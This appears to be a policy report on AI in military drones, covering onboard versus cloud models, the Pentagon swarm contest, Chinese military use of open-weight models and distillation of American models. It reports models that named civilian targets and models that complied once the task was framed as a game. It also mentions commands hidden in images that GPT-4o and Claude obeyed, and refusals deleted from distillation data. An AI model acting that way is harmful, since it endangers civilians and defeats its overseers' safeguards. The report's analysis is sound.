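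Other tests concern judgement. For *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the testing company Vals AI gave models drone and satellite pictures and told them to pick out people and targets. The models generally complied, and often chose civilians as targets. Some refused at first but complied when the testers made the task look like a game. GPT-6 Astra kept naming targets, although the testers followed 20 of its reports with images of the aftermath. Several of these models run in data centres and are far too large for a drone, so greater size had not solved the problem. An equally capable model small enough for a drone would presumably make many of the same mistakes, and no one could stop it once the link failed.

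Speed may be the hardest of GovAI's objections to overcome. At nine tokens a second, an Orin Nano Super needs 1.1 seconds to write a ten-token command, during which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 31 metres. If the model first reasons for 200 tokens, the drone flies more than 600 metres before the model starts writing the command. Nemotron, at 130 tokens a second on a larger Jetson, would finish the same reasoning in about 1.5 seconds, while the drone flew 43 metres. That is fast enough to choose which road to search but far too slow to steer into a moving truck. The general-purpose model would probably make a decision every few seconds, and a small tracking model like those already used in Ukraine would do the steering.

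Other models control movement directly. Nvidia says a Thor can run one such robot-control model, PI 0.5, at 120 "action tokens" a second. Such models may eventually combine fast control with some general understanding, but controlling a robot arm in a warehouse is easier than controlling a drone under fire. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, August 2026) reports that drone autonomy is improving but still needs significant involvement from pilots. GovAI therefore advises the US military to keep training large numbers of pilots.

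### Dividing the work between drone and server

A military that wants the best available model has to reach it over a link. The enemy can jam the link, use its transmissions to find the drone, or try to feed the drone false data. A model on board avoids these dangers but is less capable. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that most future operations will take place where connections are poor or absent. A force that followed this advice could not make its drones depend on a data centre, but it would still gain a great deal from using the stronger model there whenever the link worked.

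GovAI therefore expects militaries to combine several approaches. In the example of the tank under the trees, a large model in a data centre might analyse satellite images the night before, propose an area to search and write instructions for the drone. During the flight, a small model on board would compare the camera image with those instructions. If the result was uncertain and the link was working, the drone could send back a single picture instead of continuous video. A 50-kilobyte picture takes 0.04 seconds to cross a link that carries ten megabits a second, though the large model would need a few more seconds to answer.

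The difficult design decision is what the drone should do when no answer comes. It could return, attack only a target that a person has already marked, or use the small model to choose a target. The last option makes the weapon autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and leaves the most serious decision to the weakest model in the system. A better onboard model would make that option less dangerous but would also make commanders more willing to use it.

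A compromise is to put the computer in a nearby vehicle or on a larger drone flying behind the others. Either can carry one or more Thors, but if the enemy jams its link or destroys it, every drone that relies on it loses that computing power at once.

OpenAI's cloud-only term permits most of this division of labour, since a different company's model could do the onboard part.

### Captured drones and stolen weights

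Drones often crash in enemy territory, and some survive nearly intact. Ukrainian specialists identified the computers in captured Russian drones, and their findings are the main source for Bondar's account of the software that reportedly runs on the V2U. If a drone carried an American company's model, its captors would try to copy the weights. GovAI cites this risk as one reason AI companies may refuse to let their models run in combat zones.

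Encryption only partly protects the weights on a captured drone. The manufacturer can encrypt the stored weights and lock the key inside the chip, so that someone who removes the storage finds only unreadable data. But the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them. A data centre can check who is asking before releasing the key, whereas a drone that must work without a link has to carry everything needed for decryption. A well-equipped intelligence agency with months to work on the drone has a reasonable chance of extracting the key or the decrypted weights. A drone could erase its key when it detects a crash or tampering, but this has to work every time, even after an explosion has damaged the erasing circuit.

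The number of drones makes the problem much worse. If an army launches 10,000 drones carrying the same AI model and the enemy recovers one in a thousand in good condition, the enemy has ten to practise on and needs to succeed with only one. The company could give different batches different keys, but the weights would be the same.

The enemy's gain from stealing the model is more limited. The drone would carry a small model, not the company's largest one, and having the small model would not make the large one much easier to obtain. If a comparable open-weight model is available for download, the enemy gains little general capability. It would still gain military knowledge, since it could test camouflage and decoys against the stolen model until it found some that fooled it. Any training on secret military data might also reveal what the attacking military can recognise, and this risk is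 just as great with an open-weight model that the military has retrained.

The case for keeping a model in the cloud to protect its weights is strongest for the largest and newest models, which could not fit on a drone anyway. It weakens as models get smaller and more similar to freely available ones. A company might reasonably sell the military a small model that it would not mind losing and keep its best one in a data centre.

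### Whether AI companies should help

GovAI argues that refusing to support edge deployment has a drawback. The leading American companies keep their weights private, so a drone maker cannot retrain their models on military data. Their safeguards also make it harder to use the models to write code for military autonomy, and the companies have little reason to make models that run well outside data centres. Open-weight models avoid most of these obstacles, but GovAI judges that the best of them are Chinese. The US military may then have to choose between a Chinese model, which could have hidden vulnerabilities, and an American one that may be worse.

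For models small enough to fit on a drone, this choice may be less stark than GovAI suggests. A drone maker that wants an open American model already has several to choose from. The open models Nvidia recommends for its Jetsons include Google's Gemma and Nvidia's own Nemotron, along with the Chinese Qwen, and OpenAI has published gpt-oss-20B. General benchmarks cannot establish whether these models are good enough for combat.

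The opposing case starts with the danger of the weapons themselves. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) calls for action now that armies are testing and deploying AI-guided drones in real wars. Steckler, who works at GovAI, also warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to autonomous systems could endanger soldiers and make conflicts easier to start. A company that supplied a better onboard model would make handing over those decisions more tempting, and it could not monitor the model or reliably withdraw it once the drones were in the field. No accepted test exists for whether such a model decides as well as a trained soldier. GovAI recommends that the Pentagon develop evaluations for this, which is arguably a reason to wait for them.

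GovAI could reply that it expects militaries to field less reliable systems anyway, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly troops. If militaries are going to use onboard models, fewer civilians may die if the models are better. Anthropic accepted a version of this reasoning when it offered to help the Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable.

Both arguments depend on how much better a frontier company's drone model would be than the open-weight alternatives. If it would be only slightly better, a refusal would have little effect on the US military or on the spread of autonomous weapons. If it would be much better, a refusal might delay capable autonomous weapons by years, but it would also leave the military at a greater disadvantage if a rival got them first. Nobody outside the companies can measure the difference, because none of them has publicly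 offered such a model. Small models have improved so quickly that a delay of several years seems unlikely, but a delay of several months could still be useful if the Pentagon used it for testing.

GovAI recommends two kinds of help, only one of which would require an exception to a cloud-only rule. It suggests that companies consider developing models for the military that can run on limited hardware, which would mean abandoning the rule, at least for those models. It also suggests giving vetted defence firms access to frontier coding tools with fewer guardrails so that they can build their own autonomy software, which they could do while the weights stay in the data centre.

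Coding help may matter sooner than onboard frontier models, because the software that a model writes for a drone can be a few megabytes of ordinary code and a small vision model, which will run on a computer that drones already carry. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests that include engineering a drone to strike a moving target. Anthropic found that models could do some military and intelligence work that previously required scarce, highly trained experts. It presented the results as a reason for safety measures on its platform, including a new classifier.

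## Open-weight models and the Pentagon's drone swarm contest

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest, with up to $100 million in prizes, for software that lets one person command a group of unmanned vehicles by voice or text. OpenAI took part through partner companies, reportedly offering only its open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify. Weeks later, OpenAI promised the Pentagon that its models would stay in the cloud.

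### What the Pentagon wanted

Each drone usually needs at least one trained operator. The Navy, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, sponsored the contest. They wanted an "orchestrator" that turns plain English into detailed commands for air, ground and sea vehicles of different makes. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), a company that fails one round drops out, no newcomers may enter after the first round, and companies that perform well move straight to follow-on contracts.

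The contest had five phases over a planned six months, starting with software alone and ending with live demonstrations. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* reports that the later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The Pentagon therefore expected the software to be used until the end of an attack.

The contest's guidance for applicants, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), required the orchestrator to work with intermittent links and warned that it might eventually have to run at the edge, without access to the cloud. A model that runs only in a distant data centre could not work without that access, but an open-weight model could if it fitted on the available hardware.

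### OpenAI's part in the contest

The Pentagon selected two defence technology companies that had partnered with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Two of its unnamed sources said that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to the weapons or have authority over targets. One of the partners was Applied Intuition, and public reports do not name the other.

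StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge*, a summary of the Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI would supply only the open-source version of its technology, not its most advanced models, and would help with installation. OpenAI had not yet finalised its agreements with the partners. Its spokesperson said that the company had not submitted its own proposal and that its involvement would be minimal. There is no later public account of what the model did in the tests or whether the partners used it.

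The reports don't name the model either. One candidate is gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI published in August 2025. Its 20 billion weights take up about 10 gigabytes at four bits each, so it would fit on the larger Jetson computers but not the cheapest one.

A model that translates orders can affect what the drones attack without choosing a target itself, because its wording changes which targets they will consider. One of the sample orders in the guidance tells the vehicles to hold their position unless "a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to turn "threat" into something a drone can detect. If the model writes "any vehicle", an ambulance would set off the response. If it writes "armoured vehicle", a truck full of soldiers could drive past. A person could catch the mistake by reading the translated order before it goes out, and the guidance requires the software to give operators a realistic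 picture of what the vehicles will do by themselves.

According to Breaking Defense, a full orchestrator must not only translate but also produce a plan for several drones and adapt it to new information without stopping to ask the operator. If OpenAI's model kept to its described role, some other part of the partners' software would have had to do this planning.

Accounts of a related experiment differ on whether a human or the AI chose the targets. On 8 January, in a test called Swarm Forge, a leader drone and three followers attacked three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

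### The other companies and the missing result

Elon Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI took on a much larger role than OpenAI and were expected to work on the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, because they worried about letting it control the drones' behaviour.

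Google was also selected, but it withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, as Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported. In April, it still signed its broad agreement for classified work.

Anthropic applied to the contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* reports that the company proposed using Claude to translate spoken orders and coordinate the fleet, but not to make targeting or weapons decisions. Humans would be able to monitor the system and shut it down. The Pentagon did not select the proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI thus set nearly the same limit, that their models could pass on orders but not choose targets, although Anthropic was offering a closed model.

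The planned six months ended in the summer, but the Pentagon has not announced a winner. On 19 November it said that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The article names no competitors. The official it quotes works for a new office in charge of unmanned systems. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Under new management*, that Hegseth had ordered the office's creation in a memo. The change of management may explain some of the delay, but the department has not given a reason.

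### Whether OpenAI contradicted itself

Bloomberg's report appeared on 13 February, and OpenAI published its cloud-only promise on 28 February. From what is public, the two arrangements do not appear to conflict legally. The February agreement covers models that OpenAI itself serves to the department on classified networks. In the contest, the department was dealing with OpenAI's partners, who could have downloaded an open-weight model without asking OpenAI. It is also consistent for a company to keep its best model in a data centre and give away a weaker one.

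OpenAI's stated reason for keeping its models off edge devices is harder to reconcile with the contest. It said somebody might use them there for autonomous lethal weapons. The contest was for software that commands drones through an attack and may have to run on edge devices, so the danger was at least as great. OpenAI's red line on directing autonomous weapons also covers its technology in general, with no stated exception for open-weight models.

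OpenAI could reasonably reply that translating an order is not directing a weapon, but it has no technical way to restrict an open-weight model to translation. A partner that has the model file could also use the model to suggest targets. OpenAI would find out only if the partner disclosed it or if OpenAI's staff noticed while helping with the installation. According to DroneDJ, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would ensure that its tools were used in line with its policies. OpenAI could write this into an agreement with each partner, but it would have to trust them to comply.

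The cloud-only promise is therefore best understood as a limit on OpenAI's closed models, not as a way to keep all of the company's technology out of weapons.

### Why a location rule cannot cover open weights

A cloud-only rule works only if a provider can refuse requests, keep logs or end the service. Users can run an open-weight model themselves, without such a provider. Nobody could switch off a model that thousands of people had already downloaded the way Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for all its customers in June.

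A developer can still attach conditions through a licence. Meta's licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models, forbade military use, but researchers linked to the Chinese military used the models anyway. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, calls such conditions "paper tigers". To enforce the ban, Meta would have to discover the breach, prove who was responsible and find a court with jurisdiction over the Chinese army. Outsiders learned of this breach because the researchers published papers that named Llama. If a military kept its use secret, Meta would probably never learn of it. OpenAI, by contrast, released its gpt-oss models under a standard software licence that permits military use.

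Refusal training is the one part of the safety stack that comes with the weights, but even that can be undone, because whoever holds the file can retrain the model to refuse less. This would interest a customer like the Pentagon, whose disputed draft contract with OpenAI called for models with "minimal refusal rates", as The Intercept reported. With an open-weight model, the department could adjust the refusals itself, without OpenAI's agreement. It could also choose to make the model more cautious about some orders.

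### Llama, DeepSeek and the Chinese military

The best-known case is ChatBIT. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, a research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), built it from a Llama model with 13 billion weights and adapted it to answer military questions and analyse openly available intelligence. They compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American university researchers had built from Llama. ChatBIT scored higher on two standard measures of how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. It also correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna described incorrectly.

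This was a fairly easy test, since only one of the models had military training, but it showed that the researchers could turn a free American model into a better military assistant. They considered ChatBIT ready to answer military questions and support operations, but Cheung cites no unit that used it. ChatBIT is also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

Other Chinese projects used Llama only in simulations. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, had Llama 2 set the overall strategy for jamming enemy radar while a second AI system made the moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination raised the simulated jamming score by about 25 to 31 per cent. A research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, explored using Llama 2 to make simulated soldiers in war games behave more realistically.

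By 2025 the Chinese military's interest had moved to Chinese models. In October 2025 the Taipei Times carried a Reuters review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. The tenders are good evidence that the PLA wanted these models, but much weaker evidence that suppliers delivered them or that soldiers found them useful.

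Patents are even weaker evidence of working equipment. Beihang University filed one for using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions when targeting small, slow, low-flying aircraft. Reuters cautioned that patents do not necessarily indicate operational technology, and it could not establish whether all the products in the records existed.

Some of the performance claims also look doubtful. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a team of human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison assumes that the planners would assess a scenario every 17 seconds, which is too fast for any staff to do carefully. The system would have had to assess about 200 scenarios a second, so an ordinary simulation program may well have assessed most of them, with DeepSeek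 setting up the runs or summarising the results.

The closest thing to a fielded system is the P60, a vehicle that Norinco unveiled in February 2025 and that runs on DeepSeek. It can reportedly carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, but Reuters found no proof that troops were using it.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) gives a similar impression from a larger collection of records, more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes, and none was for a major weapons system. The collection leaves out classified requests, which presumably include the more advanced projects. It also ends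 before DeepSeek became popular with the PLA, so it is better evidence of the PLA's interest in AI in general than of its interest in open-weight models.

There is good evidence that the Chinese military is experimenting widely with open-weight language models, but very little public evidence of how it uses them in operations. The clearest case of a freely available model in a weapon used in war is still Russia's V2U drone, which runs YOLOv5, a small vision model.

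The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military. The claim may be true, but the tenders alone cannot prove it, because a military contractor can download DeepSeek's weights without the company's help or knowledge, as the makers of ChatBIT did with Meta's.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Keeping the best closed models in the cloud would deny a military almost nothing if the best open-weight models were just as good. Two estimates from late 2026 suggest that there is still a gap, but a fairly short one.

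*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, compares general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI compared only cyber skills and put open models six to seven months behind.

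The estimates are compatible, because an open-weight model can nearly match the leading models on a broad mix of tests and be further behind in a demanding specialty such as hacking. Both estimates measure the gap in time, but how much the gap affects usefulness depends on the task. A three-month lag matters little if the older model can already translate an order reliably, but a great deal if only the newest model can break into a well-defended network.

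The true gap may be wider than Raschka's figure. If public benchmarks still understate the gap by almost a factor of two, as they did in the earlier comparison with private tests, Kimi is closer to six months behind. Raschka also compared only publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones.

None of these figures is for a model running on a small drone. The largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware, just as the closed ones do, and models that fit on a drone are further behind. Cheung reports that Chinese military researchers were already giving priority to "lightweight" models for front-line computers in 2024. Open weights allow an army to run a large model such as Kimi on its own servers, or on a few racks at a forward headquarters, without anyone else's rules about what it may ask.

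### The case for and against open weights in defence

Open-weight models appeal to militaries mainly because they offer independence from suppliers. A supplier cannot impose new restrictions on a model that the military already holds, and the military can retrain the model on secret data without showing that data to anyone. The Chinese researchers who used Llama complained that it knew too little about military matters and handled Chinese poorly, but they could fix both problems themselves by retraining it. An open-weight model is also less of a loss when a drone crashes in enemy territory.

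Because users can run an open-weight model independently, everyone else loses control over it. A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to every army and armed group at once, and cannot take them back if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Cheung concludes from ChatBIT that releasing models on trust does not work and that governments need stronger oversight.

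That argument was stronger in 2024, when Chinese military researchers preferred to build on Llama, than it is now. If Amazon had kept Ergo's weights private, the PLA could have used Kimi, which is about three months ahead of Ergo. Amazon's decision to release the weights matters more to the Pentagon than to the PLA. If the Pentagon wants an open-weight model but does not trust a Chinese one, it has to accept a model about three months behind Kimi. Without American releases, it would have to accept an even worse model or depend entirely on closed suppliers.

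The case against release is strongest for the most capable closed models. If an American company published its best model tomorrow, every military would immediately gain roughly three months of general progress, by Raschka's estimate, and perhaps six or seven months in hacking. Defenders would lose the months they could have spent using the stronger model to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks.

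## Distillation of American models by Chinese military researchers

A company that keeps its best model in a data centre still sends the model's answers to customers, and anyone who collects enough answers can train another model on them. In this process, called distillation, the original model is the teacher and the new one is the student. The teacher's weights stay in the data centre, but part of its ability passes to a student that someone else owns and can run anywhere, including on a drone if the student is small enough.

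AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute between the United States and China is about people who secretly distil another company's model against that company's terms of use.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then all at Google, described the standard method in 2015. Suppose the teacher is a vision model that sorts pictures into tanks, trucks and tractors. It computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

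p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, the teacher might rate a picture 90 per cent tank, 9 per cent truck and 1 per cent tractor. At T = 2, the same scores give about 70, 22 and 7 per cent, so the less likely classes have more influence on training. The student looks at the same picture and produces its own probabilities, q_i. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss:

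L = −Σ_i p_i ln q_i

If the student assigns probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at T = 1, the loss is 0.59. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.36 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers usually add a second term that rewards the student for giving the correct label. The teacher's probabilities are more useful than the label alone because they also show that the teacher assigns this tank a higher probability of being a truck than a tractor.

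A language model estimates probabilities in the same way for every token it writes, over a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. But a customer of a cloud service normally receives only the finished text, or at most the probabilities of a few leading candidates. With text alone, the loss becomes:

L = −Σ_t ln q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the question, y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gave that token. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model on text, except that a stronger model wrote the text. The student learns less from each token than it would from the teacher's full probabilities. The customer can partly make up for this by collecting several answers to each question or by having the teacher write out its reasoning. The answer "17" gives the student only a token or two to learn from, while a page of working gives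 it several hundred and includes the method.

An army can use the first loss to shrink a vision model it already has, but a researcher who reaches Claude or ChatGPT over a network can only use the second.

### The papers that came to light in July 2026

The best public evidence of military distillation comes from Chinese journals. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews papers from 2024 to 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The foundation shared the research with Reuters, which verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases linked to the military. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) counts more than 80 papers and patents in total, including over 60 that Cheung had analysed.

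All of these papers were openly available. Neither Cheung nor Baptista explains how the papers were found or counts how many used an American model as the teacher. The collection therefore shows that some Chinese military researchers distil American models, but not how common the practice is. Cheung regards the collection as a minimum. Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers describe experiments on the models of 2023 and 2024. Researchers also have good reasons not to disclose copying.

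The clearest case comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Reuters describes it as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, whose unit numbers begin with 96. Its researchers wanted a model to summarise what source code does. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they trained a Chinese model on code summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The Chinese model could run entirely inside military networks. They reported "no significant differences" between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

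Baptista writes that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code, which is odd given the researchers' concern about secrecy. It would have made more sense to send OpenAI only harmless code and use the student model for the secret code. Either way, the unit got a private copy of one skill that OpenAI can't monitor or switch off, which keeping the model in the cloud is supposed to prevent.

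The skill was modest, though, and the teacher model, GPT-3.5, had been public for more than two years when the paper appeared in 2025. By then, anyone could download open-weight models that handled code better, so the unit would have lost little if OpenAI had blocked its access.

A team from North University of China, a school with strong ties to Chinese arms manufacturing, used Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in a family that Anthropic released in March 2024, to generate artificial examples for training a text classifier. They proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content, which would be more useful for censorship than for weapons. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the researchers presumably went through an intermediary.

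In a third case, researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. According to Cheung, they found that training their own model on these answers greatly improved its performance.

Some of the other papers have little to do with copying American abilities. One group attacked models rather than distilling them, by hiding written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed the commands. Cheung also cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to conceal where a student model came from. But its title is about planting a backdoor in federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model together,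 and the paper uses distillation to make a tampered contribution look normal. A paper by researchers linked to the PLA's Cyberspace Force is closer to Cheung's concern, because it covers removing a teacher model's watermarks while keeping what the student model has learned.

Two projects involved the kind of model a weapon might carry. The full Reuters report, carried by MyJoyOnline, describes a 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone. The drone could then analyse live video to support navigation and targeting after losing its link. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences distilled a target-recognition model until it was small enough for field computers, and tested it in simulated operations at sea with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

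Reuters does not name an American model as the teacher in either project. The researchers most likely shrank vision models they already had, so a rule keeping Claude or ChatGPT in the cloud would not have affected them. There is no public evidence that any Chinese weapon runs a model distilled from an American language model.

### The accusations against Chinese AI companies

If a Chinese company distils Claude and publishes the resulting model's weights, the Chinese military can download them instead of distilling Claude itself. This is probably the more important route, because the PLA was already requesting DeepSeek's models in tenders in 2025 and Chinese companies distil on a far larger scale than any paper in Cheung's collection describes.

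On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

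The numbers grew over the summer. The table combines the February figures with those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The rows cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges or conduct reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
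| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; sold access to Claude through a shell company, apparently to harvest the exchanges |
| SenseTime | None | No count; bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude |

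Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept the exchanges for training. One of these customers, probably affiliated with the PLA, loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu into what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi model and asked whether the person tracked in the footage was behaving abnormally. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese military user unknowingly had an American cloud model analyse surveillance data.

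The US government took up the issue in April and made its most specific accusation in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the 16th. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot denied building K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems.

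On 27 July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also pointed to how quickly Chinese models follow American ones, apparently meaning that there was no time to copy them. That argument is reasonable for Fable, which Anthropic had released only weeks before K3. But MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that a company already running a distillation pipeline needs little time.

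Anthropic's September evidence does not settle the claim about Fable. Anthropic found that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days, and that the vast majority went to Opus, an older line of models. It describes Zhipu, not Moonshot, as the lab trying to distil Fable. Still, if Anthropic's account of the harvested reasoning is accurate, Moonshot's wider denial is hard to believe.

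On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's development.

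Outsiders cannot check most of this because neither Anthropic nor the government has published the underlying logs. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long argued for export controls against China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. However, other American companies have made similar reports. Just Security notes that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024, and that Google documented attempts against Gemini. It seems very likely that large-scale distillation took place, but it is much less clear how much of a model like K3 depends on it.

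Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as American ones, which is popular but weak evidence of distillation. In a study led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, researchers got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it. Those answers could come from distillation, but the web also contains a lot of text that ChatGPT and Claude wrote, and any company that trains on the web will pick some of it up.

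### How much of the teacher's ability transfers

DeepSeek published some of the most useful figures in its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's reasoning. R1, which has 671 billion weights, solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. Of the smaller models, one with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 per cent. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, the 32-billion-weight model 62.1 per cent and the 1.5-billion-weight model 33.8 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

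A student can therefore come close to its teacher in mathematics at a twentieth of the size. The gap was somewhat wider in science, which depends more on stored facts. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it reached only 47 per cent on the contest problems, much worse than the model that had copied R1.

DeepSeek had full access to its own teacher, but the method can also work through a cloud service, and with surprisingly little data. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini and trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on them. Its score on the same contest rose from 8 problems out of 30 to 15, and the Gemini teacher solved 18, though 30 problems is a small test. The Qwen model had already learned a lot of mathematics, so the examples probably taught it mainly to work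 through problems at greater length.

Evidence is mixed on how well distilled models handle tasks that their training examples don't cover. Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs impressed human raters by copying its style, but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the training data. But Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in its own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects.

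Both findings may be right, since the earlier student models learned mostly from finished answers, while the campaigns Anthropic describes targeted reasoning. Checking intermediate steps is useful in chemistry as well as in programming, provided the model already has some knowledge of chemistry. Distillation won't add facts that neither the student model nor the examples contain. Anthropic gave no scores for its experiments, so the size of the effect is unknown.

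Kratsios acknowledged in his April memorandum, quoted by Asia Times, that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected capabilities into a cheaper system under local control, but does not make anyone independent of frontier AI. Unit 96941's student model fits that description, since it apparently matched GPT-3.5 at summarising code but nothing suggests that it did so at any other task.

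Safeguards transfer poorly in distillation. The student model learns to refuse requests only if its training examples include refusals, and the people assembling the examples can delete them. Distillation can therefore produce a model that is less capable than the original but more willing to help with weapons.

### Flying and seeing

A language model's text is poor training material for most of what a strike drone has to do. To follow a truck, an onboard vision model has to locate it in each picture, many times a second. The model learns this from thousands of frames with the truck's exact position marked, including frames with smoke, snow and camouflage nets. A sentence from Claude saying that a truck is near the left edge of the picture is too vague to steer by.

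A model that accepts pictures could mark the trucks itself, and a drone maker could use those labels to train a small vision model. This would count as distillation, but it probably wouldn't be very valuable, because people can do the same labelling fairly cheaply and the small model would copy the larger one's mistakes. Large models still make serious mistakes with this kind of material. Vals AI, for example, found them choosing civilians as targets.

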